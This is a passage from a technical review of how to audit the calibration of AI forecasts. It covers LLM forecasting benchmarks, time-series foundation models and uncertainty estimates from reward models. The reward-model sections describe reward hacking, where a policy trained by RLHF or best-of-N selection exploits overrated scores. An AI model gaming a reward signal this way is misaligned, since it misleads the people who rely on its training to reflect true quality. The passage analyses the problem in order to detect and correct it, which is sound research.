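The overconfident forecaster only appears to have a special problem with large numbers. Grouping questions by their answers could therefore explain much of the decline that the benchmark found. It doesn't explain the good coverage for answers between 1 and 10, where the simple model predicts a slight drop. Small counts may be easier, or the AI models may really be worse with large quantities.

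Grouping the questions by the model's stated median, which the prompt already collects, would avoid the dilemma and settle the matter.

The same problem affects another of the benchmark's results. Qin and Andriushchenko divide both the interval's width and the forecast's error by the true answer, and find that the two ratios rise together. They take this as a sign that models widen their intervals when their forecasts are less accurate. But an unexpectedly small answer makes both ratios large, so they would tend to rise together even if the widths were unrelated to difficulty. Dividing by the stated median instead would avoid this problem too.

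### Intervals that hardly widen

In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues published FermiEval, the order-of-magnitude questions used earlier to compare stated intervals with token probabilities. The questions come from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Each answer is recorded as the exponent of a power of ten, so the 10 trillion pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania become 13. The researchers used 500 questions to adjust the intervals and 500 to test them. They tested small, cheap models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

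On average, 99% intervals contained about 65% of the answers, and coverage hardly rose with the stated confidence level. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's results with two possible explanations.

| Stated level | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed coverage | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Normal distributions 2.8 times too narrow | 44% | 51% | 64% |
| Model sees a random 65% slice of its distribution | 59% | 62% | 64% |

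If the model's distributions were normal and simply too narrow, coverage would rise much more steeply. Epstein and colleagues propose instead that the model has a "perception tunnel". On each call, it considers only a random slice of its full distribution, containing a share $\beta$ of the probability, and treats the slice as the whole. A central interval at level $c$ then contains a share $c$ of the slice, so its true coverage is

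$$c\,\beta.$$

Coverage can't exceed $\beta$ at any stated level. Setting $\beta=0.65$ fits the observed coverage fairly well, given that each observed value has a standard error of about two percentage points.

A simpler explanation, which also fits, is that the model may give almost the same interval whatever confidence level the prompt requests. The interval scores support this. The penalty for a miss is twice as large at 95% as at 90%, and GPT-4o-mini's average score almost exactly doubled, from 27.9 to 55.6. The penalty at 99% is five times the penalty at 95%, and the score was 4.3 times as high, so the intervals widened only a little. Asking for 50% intervals would help to separate the explanations, because coverage would be about 33% under the tunnel theory but about 60% if the intervals stayed the same.

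The tunnel theory also implies that an auditor can correct a model's intervals by asking for a 90% interval many times, then taking the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that the result approaches the correct interval for continuous distributions, whatever the size of the slice. The method depends on the slice moving at random from call to call, and would fail if the model kept returning the same interval.

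Conformal prediction, the remedy they tested, brought coverage close to every target. At the 99% level, it reduced the average interval score of three models by 59%. The method extends both ends of every interval by the same number of powers of ten. At the 99% level, that number equals the fifth-largest miss among the 500 questions used to set the adjustment, so a few very bad answers determine how much all later intervals are widened, including those for easy questions.

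Calibration is harder to examine closely because the answers are whole powers of ten. Suppose a model gives 20% to $10^{12}$, 60% to $10^{13}$ and 20% to $10^{14}$. No range has exactly 90% probability, so a 90% interval must include all three values, and it will always contain the answer if the probabilities are right. A calibrated model should have coverage above 90% on these questions, so the shortfall is worse than the gap from 90% suggests. The PIT value for the answer $10^{13}$ could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The randomised PIT would still give a valid histogram, but most of the detail in the middle would be random. It also requires a probability for every power of ten, which is available from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities but not from its stated intervals.

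### Facts instead of forecasts

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, April 2026) reported much lower coverage for newer models. The researchers asked eleven models 400 questions about existing statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and GPT-5.2 reached 20.0%. Raising the reasoning effort had no consistent effect on coverage.

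The prompt's wording may have caused part of this. In one published prompt, the model had to give a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". For a survey result, that phrase usually refers to sampling error, which is small in a large survey. A model that followed this convention would give a very narrow interval even if its estimate of the percentage was uncertain. Asking for a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value would test this explanation.

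The intervals were also in the wrong place. On American health data, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Wider intervals would contain more of the true values, but correcting the downward bias would be better.

Unanswered questions distorted comparisons between reasoning-effort settings. At the lowest setting, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its reasoning budget and failed to answer 88.8% of the questions. Its typical error on the rest was 5.9%, compared with about 24% at the highest setting, where it answered every question. Hobor and colleagues attribute the lower error to the answered questions being easier.

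*Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (February 2026) contains an even clearer case in which width was not the main problem. Eight models predicted ranges for the performance of algorithms. The ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true confidence intervals, but coverage was 15.4% for GPT-5 and 13.0% for Gemini 3, compared with 36.5% for random guessing.

### Replaying simulated worlds

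An auditor normally sees one outcome per question. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this limit with computer simulations. The researchers pause a simulated world, give a model a written description of it, and ask about its future. They then run the world forward 1,000 times with different random numbers, which gives a close approximation of the true distribution for every question.

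One of the simulators is FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. On 300 numerical questions, the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile contained between 22% and 77% of the replayed outcomes, depending on which of 24 models made the forecast. The ranges may have been too narrow, but forecasts for 150 turns ahead were also far too low, because the models underestimated how much the civilisations would grow. Outcomes exceeded the models' 75% quantiles in 55.8% of these forecasts, instead of the expected 25%. Lee and colleagues found that forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States were also too low.

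The 1,000 replays almost eliminate chance error within each question, but all 300 questions come from eight games. If something about those games made growth unusually fast, it would skew the results for many questions in the same way. Lee and colleagues also used the lowest reasoning setting each model supported, so the results may understate what the models can do.

They also report that every model overestimated rare events in a city simulator, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30% when the true average was 1.5%. But the researchers selected these questions because their true probabilities were at most 5%. Even a calibrated forecaster would overestimate on such a set if it couldn't tell exactly which events were rare. Grouping questions by the models' stated probabilities would again be the fairer test.

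These audits include detailed results for named models only up to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those results do not measure the calibration of the later GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 models.

### Models trained on time series

Large neural networks are not always overconfident. *Time-series foundation models* learn from many sequences of numbers and can then forecast a new sequence without further training. In *Beyond Accuracy* (October 2025), Adler, Chang and colleagues tested five of these models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. They compared them with N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset, and ARIMA, a standard statistical method.

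The calibration score is the average gap between each forecast quantile's stated level and the share of outcomes that fell below it, taken over the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. A calibrated model would score close to 0, and the worst possible score is 0.5.

| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
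| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| New York crime, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| US patents, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

The foundation models did well on five of the six datasets and were not generally overconfident. The study also measured their average shortfall in coverage for 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals, which helps in comparing them with language models. If GPT-5.4's distributions in QuantSightBench were normal and their only fault was being too narrow, its shortfall would be about 0.12. Outside the patent data, the largest shortfall for any foundation model was 0.105, and most were close to zero or negative.

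Adler and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. The foundation models learn by minimising a proper score for quantiles, which penalises overly narrow forecasts. But their task is also different, because they are given a long numerical history of the quantity, while a language model answering a news question may have to work out the relevant history itself.

The comparison with ARIMA overstates the foundation models' advantage. Adler and colleagues also tested every method on pure random noise, for which ARIMA should be nearly perfect. Its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, which suggests a problem with how the researchers calculated them, not a weakness of the method. The foundation models' small errors on the same noise, between 0.004 and 0.012, are better evidence of their quality.

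All the methods were overconfident on patents, but this result is hard to interpret. The test data covered only 132 months and each forecast ran for 64, so only two forecasts could fit without overlapping. A single change in the number of patents across many fields could have caused most of the misses.

Models did become overconfident when they made long forecasts by feeding their own predictions back in as data. Adler and colleagues got better calibration by drawing 100 random continuations of the series than by extending it along a few fixed quantiles. Predicting more steps at a time also improved calibration.

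*$t_0$* (September 2026) introduces another time-series model and measures coverage over 97 tasks. It reports the share of outcomes below each quantile as well as the share inside each interval, which is more informative than the interval share alone.

### What forecasting tournaments reveal

Metaculus runs a benchmark called FutureEval, in which developers enter their own forecasting agents, or bots. The benchmark also includes a leaderboard of models that all use one fixed prompt, and professional human forecasters answer some of the questions (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, about 31% of them numerical. Bots can submit a complete distribution for a numerical question, so FutureEval provides much more data for a calibration audit than a benchmark that collects only intervals.

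The published results don't include a calibration audit of forecasting agents. Metaculus compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professionals. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability (or density) for the outcome divided by the professionals'. On 21 continuous questions, the bots averaged +3.47, so they typically gave the outcome about 3.5% more density than the professionals did. Metaculus warns against reading much into so few questions. Even a reliable lead wouldn't show that the bots were calibrated, because both teams' distributions could be too narrow.

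The team result is also weak evidence of how well calibrated the individual bots are. Metaculus averages the members' distributions, and when the members disagree, the average is wider than a typical member's forecast, so a team could be calibrated even if its bots are overconfident.

Two features of the data would affect a PIT histogram. The platform rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's allowed range, so the worst failures are missing from the data. Some developers also found they could raise their scores by concentrating all their probability on whole numbers, producing what Metaculus calls "porcupine" distributions. Such a forecast may be sensible when the outcome is a count, but an auditor has to use the randomised PIT to allow for the spikes.

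ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, offers even less information about numerical distributions because it asks only yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raised this in April 2026, pointing out that most of its clients need a distribution over several options or a continuous range. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the shortcomings of AI benchmarks, but the limitation is real.)

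A reliability diagram of yes-or-no probabilities can't show how wide the underlying distribution is. Suppose two systems predict 10,000 car registrations, one with a standard deviation of 1,000 and the other with 100. Both would give a 50% chance that registrations exceed 10,000, but the first would give a 31% chance that they exceed 10,500 and the second almost 0%. A benchmark would need questions about several thresholds for the same quantity to recover the distribution.

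Some ForecastBench results may not measure the model's own calibration. Good Judgment reports that when prompts included prediction market forecasts, GPT-4.5's answers correlated with them at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A reliability diagram for those answers would mostly show the market's calibration.

### Who publishes a histogram

Full PIT histograms are more common in audits of weather and physics models than in audits of language models. *TORNADO* (November 2026) shows them for simulated turbulence. *SimCast-S2S* (August 2026) uses them for rainfall forecasts made weeks ahead and adds a chi-square measure of how far they are from flat. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (February 2026) applies PIT diagnostics to time-series models that predict university enrolment.

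| Audit | Date | Evidence about numerical distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | October 2025 | Coverage at four levels, interval scores |
| Adler and colleagues | October 2025 | Average gaps for nine quantiles and four intervals |
| Hobor and colleagues | April 2026 | Coverage at one level |
| *QuantSightBench* | April 2026 | Coverage at three levels, interval scores |
| FutureEval | Spring 2026 | Scores relative to other forecasters |
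| Lee and colleagues | November 2026 | Coverage of one interval, share of outcomes above one quantile |
| *TORNADO* | November 2026 | PIT histograms |

Benchmark designers seem to give calibration a low priority. Xu and colleagues list the main metrics of 25 forecasting benchmarks. Calibration appears in two entries, and interval coverage and PIT values appear in none. Most of the benchmarks use accuracy, a proper score or financial returns.

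### An audit with data already collected

QuantSightBench's existing forecasts could provide much more information. The lower end, median and upper end of each forecast divide the possible answers into four groups. If the intervals are central, these groups should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the outcomes. The table shows the expected counts for 1,000 questions. The last two columns describe systems with the same coverage as GPT-5.4, 75.3%.

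| Position of the outcome | Calibrated | Too narrow | Centred too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower end | 50 | 124 | 5 |
| Lower end to median | 450 | 376 | 167 |
| Median to upper end | 450 | 376 | 586 |
| Above the upper end | 50 | 124 | 242 |

These counts would show whether GPT-5.4's forecasts tend to be too low, too high or neither. They wouldn't distinguish intervals that are too narrow from occasional huge misses. If 84% of its forecasts were calibrated and the other 16% missed by a huge factor, half in each direction, the counts would nearly match the "too narrow" column.

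The distance of each miss can separate these cases. For an outcome $y$ above the median $m$, with upper end $U$, an approximate pull on the logarithmic scale is

$$z = 1.645\,\frac{\ln y-\ln m}{\ln U-\ln m}.$$

For outcomes below the median, the auditor does the same with the lower end of the interval and makes the result negative. Intervals that are uniformly too narrow would produce many pulls of 2 or 3. Unit mistakes would produce a few pulls of 10 or more, and the auditor could check those by hand, along with a random sample of the other questions.

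Next, the auditor should split the questions by features known before the outcome: the stated median, the relative width, the number of searches and the topic. The eight topics range from 258 questions about business and technology to 55 about education, so the check could find only large calibration errors in the smaller groups. The auditor should also group questions by event when calculating confidence intervals, and report each model's unusable answers.

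FutureEval could publish a full PIT histogram for every bot. One season has about 90 numerical questions, enough to detect a bot whose 90% intervals cover only 80% of outcomes. Detecting coverage of 85% would take more than three seasons, during which developers may change their bots. Metaculus's own bots keep the same model and prompt throughout a season, so they are the best ones to start with. Metaculus already gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes may be correlated. It also often shares data with researchers, so an outside auditor could do this work without collecting new forecasts.

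## Auditing the uncertainty of reward models

A forecasting question eventually gets an answer that everyone can see. The quantity a reward model estimates often stays hidden. A *reward model* scores another model's responses, usually as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers typically train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the response a person preferred. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the two rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ into a preference probability:

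$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A-r_B), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, a person should prefer A with probability 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training makes a language model, called the *policy*, more likely to write responses that receive high rewards. Both uses favour responses with mistakenly high rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sign of this *reward hacking*, which is that as training continues, the rewards diverge from the scores of a stronger model that stands in for true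 quality.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives an example of how one bad score can distort training. The prompt asks for a brief, practical tip, and the policy writes four responses. The reward model gives a helpful response 8 and a long, padded one 20. A common training algorithm subtracts the group's mean, here 9, and divides by its standard deviation. The helpful response gets −0.15 and the padded one +1.66, so training discourages the better answer. If the reward model had also given the padded response a large uncertainty, the algorithm could have given that score less weight.

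### How reward models state uncertainty

The most common method is an ensemble, which scores each answer with several reward models and uses the mean score as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for one answer about who created Superman varied widely. To save computing time, developers often share one language model among all the members and train only a small network, or "head", for each. Dropout also saves computing time, by running a single model repeatedly with different parts switched off at random.

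Small ensembles give poor estimates of spread. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the estimated variance is typically off by 71%. This error also distorts the pulls. Even in the best case, where the true reward and the five scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the pull width is about 1.55 instead of 1, because the five scores sometimes lie close together by chance. With 20 members, it is 1.08. An auditor can avoid the problem by ranking the true reward among the members' scores, as in a rank histogram.

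A Bayesian last layer needs only one model. The language model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers $z$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The method keeps a normal distribution over the weights instead of a single best value, which gives the reward a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},$$

where the matrix $H$ summarises how the responses in the training pairs differed. The uncertainty is large for a response with features that those pairs rarely varied.

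Other reward models output a mean and a variance directly, or several quantiles, which can also describe a skewed distribution.

An ensemble or a Bayesian last layer measures uncertainty about the reward due to limited training data. When a model learns a variance or quantiles from individual ratings, its distribution also includes disagreement between raters. The auditor has to know which quantity the stated distribution describes before choosing an outcome to compare it with.

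### Ratings as outcomes

If people rate responses on a scale from 1 to 5, an auditor can compute PIT values and pulls. Because the scale is discrete, the histogram needs the randomised PIT, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes for whole-number outcomes. If the model outputs a normal distribution, the auditor first has to divide its probability among the ratings, for example by assigning the probability between 3.5 and 4.5 to a rating of 4.

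If the model predicts average opinion, the auditor has to include rater noise when calculating the pulls, as with the unemployment survey earlier. The uncertainty of a model that predicts one person's rating should already include this noise, so the auditor should compare its predictions with single ratings.

Researchers sometimes use another model in place of human raters. Banerjee and colleagues treated a separate reward model's scores as the true rewards when they tested a training method based on ensembles. Such an audit measures agreement between models and misses any error they share. In another experiment, they asked language models for the range of scores that a diverse population would give a text, and defined the true reward as the middle of that range. That was enough to compare training methods, but it can't test whether the ranges are calibrated, because the middle of each range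 has zero error by definition.

### Preferences have no zero point

Pairwise preference data contain no observed rewards. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the preference probabilities don't change either. The constant can differ between prompts, because people compare responses to the same prompt. Computing a pull requires a true reward on a known scale, which preferences don't supply.

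The lack of a fixed zero can also inflate an ensemble's uncertainty. If two members agree on every comparison but one scores every response 5 points higher, the standard deviation of their scores for each response is about 3.5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, addresses this with a training penalty that keeps rewards near zero. Another solution is to subtract one response's score from the other's within each member, which cancels the constant offset, and then measure how much the differences vary across members.

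An auditor can still check the predicted preference probabilities with a reliability diagram, but each pair has to appear in both orders. If the auditor always listed the preferred response first, the first response would win every time, whatever the model predicted. Including both orders makes the diagram symmetric around its centre but doesn't double the evidence.

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, applies such checks to four methods: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight adapters (small trainable additions to a language model), dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers started from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and trained on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 preference pairs. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preferences.

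Expected calibration errors were typically below 0.10, and no method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that left the language model unchanged did much better when that model had already been trained on reward modelling. The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 50%, which limits how large a calibration error can be, and they were slightly overconfident when they gave more extreme probabilities.

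The researchers also tested bounds on the preference probability. They gave each reward a range of plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation, then combined the top of one range with the bottom of the other. For rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a multiple of 2, the bounds are 55% and 86%. The multiple was 2 for the small-head ensemble and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer. None of these bounds has a stated probability of containing the truth, so their coverage can't be checked against a target.

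*RewardUQ* introduces a calibration error metric for the bounds. It sorts pairs by their upper bound and adds a penalty only where the preference occurred more often than the bound allows. The errors were typically below 0.04, but a low error is weak evidence that the widths were right. A model that always gave an upper bound of 100% would have zero error. So would a model with calibrated probabilities and no width, since its upper bounds would equal the observed frequencies.

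To test the widths of a reward model's distributions over the preference probability, an auditor would need many people to judge each pair. With only one label per pair, the auditor can't distinguish between two distributions that have the same mean, as with the Beta distributions over a single election.

### Success rates for reasoning steps

A *process reward model* scores an unfinished solution, usually step by step. Developers often interpret the score as the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer. An auditor can test this interpretation by having the language model finish the same partial solution many times. The share of correct answers estimates its true success rate.

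In *Know What You Don't Know* (June 2025), Park, Greenewald and colleagues used this method to test three process reward models. Six language models each wrote eight solutions per problem, then completed every partial solution eight times. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2024 and 2025.

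The researchers drew histograms of the reward model's score minus the language model's estimated success rate. Most of the errors were positive, especially for weak language models and hard problems. Some histograms had a peak near +1, where the reward model predicted almost certain success but the language model failed nearly every time. Chance can't explain such cases. If the true success rate were 90%, the probability of eight failures in a row would be about 1 in 100 million.

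One cause is that the reward model has no information about which language model will finish the solution. A strong model may easily finish a half-written proof that a weak one can't.

Park and colleagues then retrained the reward models to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate for a given language model. The table shows results for the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The squared error is measured against the estimated success rate, using the corrected model's median as its prediction.

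| Problems | Language model | Squared error before | After | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| AIME | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| AIME | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.289 | 0.072 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-7B | 0.414 | 0.069 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

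Before the correction, overestimates accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH-500, depending on the language model, and at least 96% on AIME. Always predicting failure would have roughly matched the near-perfect result for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, because that model solved only 0.4% of the problems on a single attempt.

The correction matters when a system uses the scores to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for at least one success with probability $C$ is

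$$N=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up. The researchers set $C$ to 99% and allowed up to 64 attempts. On MATH-500, the uncorrected scores were so high that the system made about one attempt per problem, and Llama-3.2-1B got 23% right. With corrected scores, it used 64% of the allowed attempts and got 46% right, close to the 48% it reached with all 64.

Eight completions give a noisy estimate of the success rate. At a true rate of 50%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, which adds about 0.03 to the squared error of even a perfect prediction. This is small compared with most of the original errors, but not with some of the corrected ones.

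The noise also spreads out the quantiles that the corrected model learns. Suppose a group of partial solutions all have a true success rate of exactly 50%. The 10% quantile of their estimated rates is 25%, or two successes in eight, so a model trained on these estimates should predict 25% for that quantile. A system that used 25% as a lower limit for the true rate would make 17 attempts instead of the 7 it needs.

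The same eight completions could support a much better audit. Earlier, the spread of a distribution over a probability was untestable because an election happens only once. Here, all eight completions share one unknown success rate. If $b(p)$ is the stated density of that rate, the model's implied probability of $k$ successes is

$$P(k)=\int_0^1 \binom{8}{k}p^k(1-p)^{8-k}\,b(p)\,dp.$$

The distributions Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but the first gives a 9.1% chance of eight successes in eight attempts and the second only 2.3%. The auditor can compute randomised probability integral transform (PIT) values from the numbers of successes and plot these values in a histogram, without knowing the true rates. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems, of which there were only 60 from AIME, because partial solutions to the same problem are related.

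Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) come closest to a PIT check in *Distributional Process Reward Models*. Their model predicts the whole quantile function of the success rate. To decide when to stop training, they compare each quantile's stated level with the share of outcomes below it and choose the version with the smallest total gap. That total gap is the area between the cumulative PIT plot and the diagonal, but they use it only for this choice and publish Brier scores, expected calibration errors and a quantile loss as their results.

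Those results are also less encouraging than the earlier study's. On AIME, with R1-Qwen-7B as the language model, the calibration error fell from 0.770 to 0.423 with the new method and to 0.433 with a simple form of quantile regression. The studies built the correction and the test set differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they show that a correction learned on easier problems can leave a large error on harder ones. Ma and colleagues' method also made some estimates worse. For the reward model ReasonEval-7B and solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH-500, it raised the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.216.

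### A coverage guarantee for ratings

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, published in June 2026, uses ratings of helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm from three datasets. The researchers trained a reward model to output a series of quantiles with equal probability between neighbours, and held back 20% of the training data for calibration. For each held-back response, they counted how many adjacent gaps between quantiles it took to cover the actual rating, starting from the narrowest block. They then used conformal prediction to set the number of gaps in every new interval for 90% coverage.

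The published results don't include these intervals' actual coverage. The researchers ranked test responses by stated uncertainty and measured the prediction error on the more certain half. The last row uses an ordinary reward model and a random half of the responses.

| Mean squared error | Helpfulness | Overall quality | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, more certain half | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |
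| Best competing method, more certain half | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |

This suggests that the stated uncertainty helps identify reliable scores, though better predictions overall would also lower the error. The results in the table don't test calibration, because they and the ranking would stay the same if every interval were ten times as wide.

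The widths matter when the method reaches training, because it gives each response a weight of

$$\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance}+\text{noise variance}}.$$

The method calculates the noise by dividing the full width of the 90% interval by 1.645. For a normal distribution, that width is 3.29 standard deviations, so the result is twice the true standard deviation. If the signal and the noise both had a variance of 1, the correct weight would be 50%, but the formula would give 20%. Ranking by uncertainty could not reveal this error.

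The method's guarantee for nearly every individual response would be valuable if it held in practice, because a policy could then favour any kind of response without making the intervals less reliable. But the proof assumes that the learned quantiles approach the true ones, in which case intervals between them have the right coverage even without the conformal step. The guarantee therefore comes mostly from this assumption. The proof also requires each response's ratings to have a single peak, which excludes responses that some people love and others hate.

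The most serious assumption is that new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration data. "Nearly every response" refers to that distribution, and optimisation can select for the exceptions. Suppose the intervals fail on 1% of ordinary responses, and the reward model greatly overrates all of them. Best-of-16 sampling would return one of them 15% of the time, and best-of-64 sampling 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning could train the policy to write almost nothing else. The researchers acknowledge that a severe change in the responses may make the method less reliable, and leave broader tests during reinforcement learning to future work.

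### Choosing the best response breaks calibration

No published study of reward models appears to report a PIT histogram or a pull distribution. Researchers instead report expected calibration errors, Brier scores, quantile losses and the error on the responses a model is most certain about. Park and colleagues show histograms that resemble pull distributions, but they do not divide the errors by a stated uncertainty.

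Even a flat PIT histogram over ordinary responses would not be enough, because a reward model that passes this check can still be badly biased on selected responses. Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's estimate $e$ is the true reward plus an independent error, also with mean 0 and variance 1. Banerjee and colleagues use the same kind of noise model, with variances that differ between responses. The reward model reports $N(e,1)$, a normal distribution with mean $e$ and variance 1, which correctly reflects the size of its error.

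For a random response, the pull is the error with its sign reversed, so the pulls follow a standard normal distribution and the PIT histogram is flat. Suppose instead that a system generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest estimate. The estimates have a variance of 2, and the largest of 16 normal values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected response's average estimate is $1.77\times\sqrt2\approx2.50$. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from the true rewards and half from the errors, so on average half of the selected response's estimate is error and its true reward is only 1.25.

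| | Random response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 0 | 2.50 |
| Mean true reward | 0 | 1.25 |
| Mean pull | 0 | −1.25 |
| Pull width | 1 | 0.80 |
| PIT values in the lowest tenth | 10% | 48% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 69% |

With 64 responses, the mean pull would be about −1.7. An auditor who looked only at the pull width of the selected responses would conclude that the model was underconfident.

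The estimates were already wrong before the selection. High estimates were too high and low ones too low, but these errors cancelled in the PIT histogram. Someone with the true rewards could have found the problem by grouping random responses by their estimates and comparing each group's estimate with its average true reward. Responses with an estimate of 2 have an average true reward of only 1.

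A reward model that allowed for this would output $N(e/2,\,1/2)$, the actual distribution of true rewards among responses with estimate $e$. This forecast is auto-calibrated, meaning that true rewards follow the predicted distribution for every value of $e$. Selecting responses by $e$ changes only how often each value occurs, so the forecast stays calibrated. For the best of 16, it predicts an average reward of 1.25, and its 90% intervals still cover 90% of the true rewards.

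The correction doesn't improve the choice itself, because halving every estimate leaves the same response on top. To change the choice, the system also has to use differences in uncertainty between responses. Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty for normally distributed rewards, which replaces the mean $\mu$ with

$$\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. A reward model that states half the correct standard deviation would therefore apply only a quarter of the intended penalty. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice between three responses with different uncertainties. A policy that ignored the uncertainties did worse than its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for one that used them. But the second policy knew the exact variances, which a real reward model has to estimate.

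Auto-calibration protects against selection from a fixed pool of responses, but reinforcement learning changes the pool. Suppose the policy learns a style of writing that the reward model scores less accurately, raising the error variance from 1 to 4. The average true reward among responses with an estimate of 2.5 is then 0.5, but the corrected forecast is still 1.25.

An audit of a reward model therefore has to include responses from the policy it helped to train, and the winners of best-of-N sampling if the system uses it. The auditor should collect new human ratings for these responses and compare their pulls with those of ordinary responses. A handful of ratings would be enough to detect a mean pull of −1.25, while detecting a mean pull of −0.25 with 80% power takes about 125 independent ratings. Developers should repeat the check during training, because each update can lead the policy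 to new mistakes in the reward model.

With pairwise preferences, the auditor can ask people to compare a selected response with a random one. If the rewards in the example are on the Bradley–Terry scale, an estimated advantage of 2.5 implies people will prefer the selected response 92% of the time. If the true advantage is 1.25, they will prefer it only 78% of the time, and a reliability diagram of such comparisons would show the gap.
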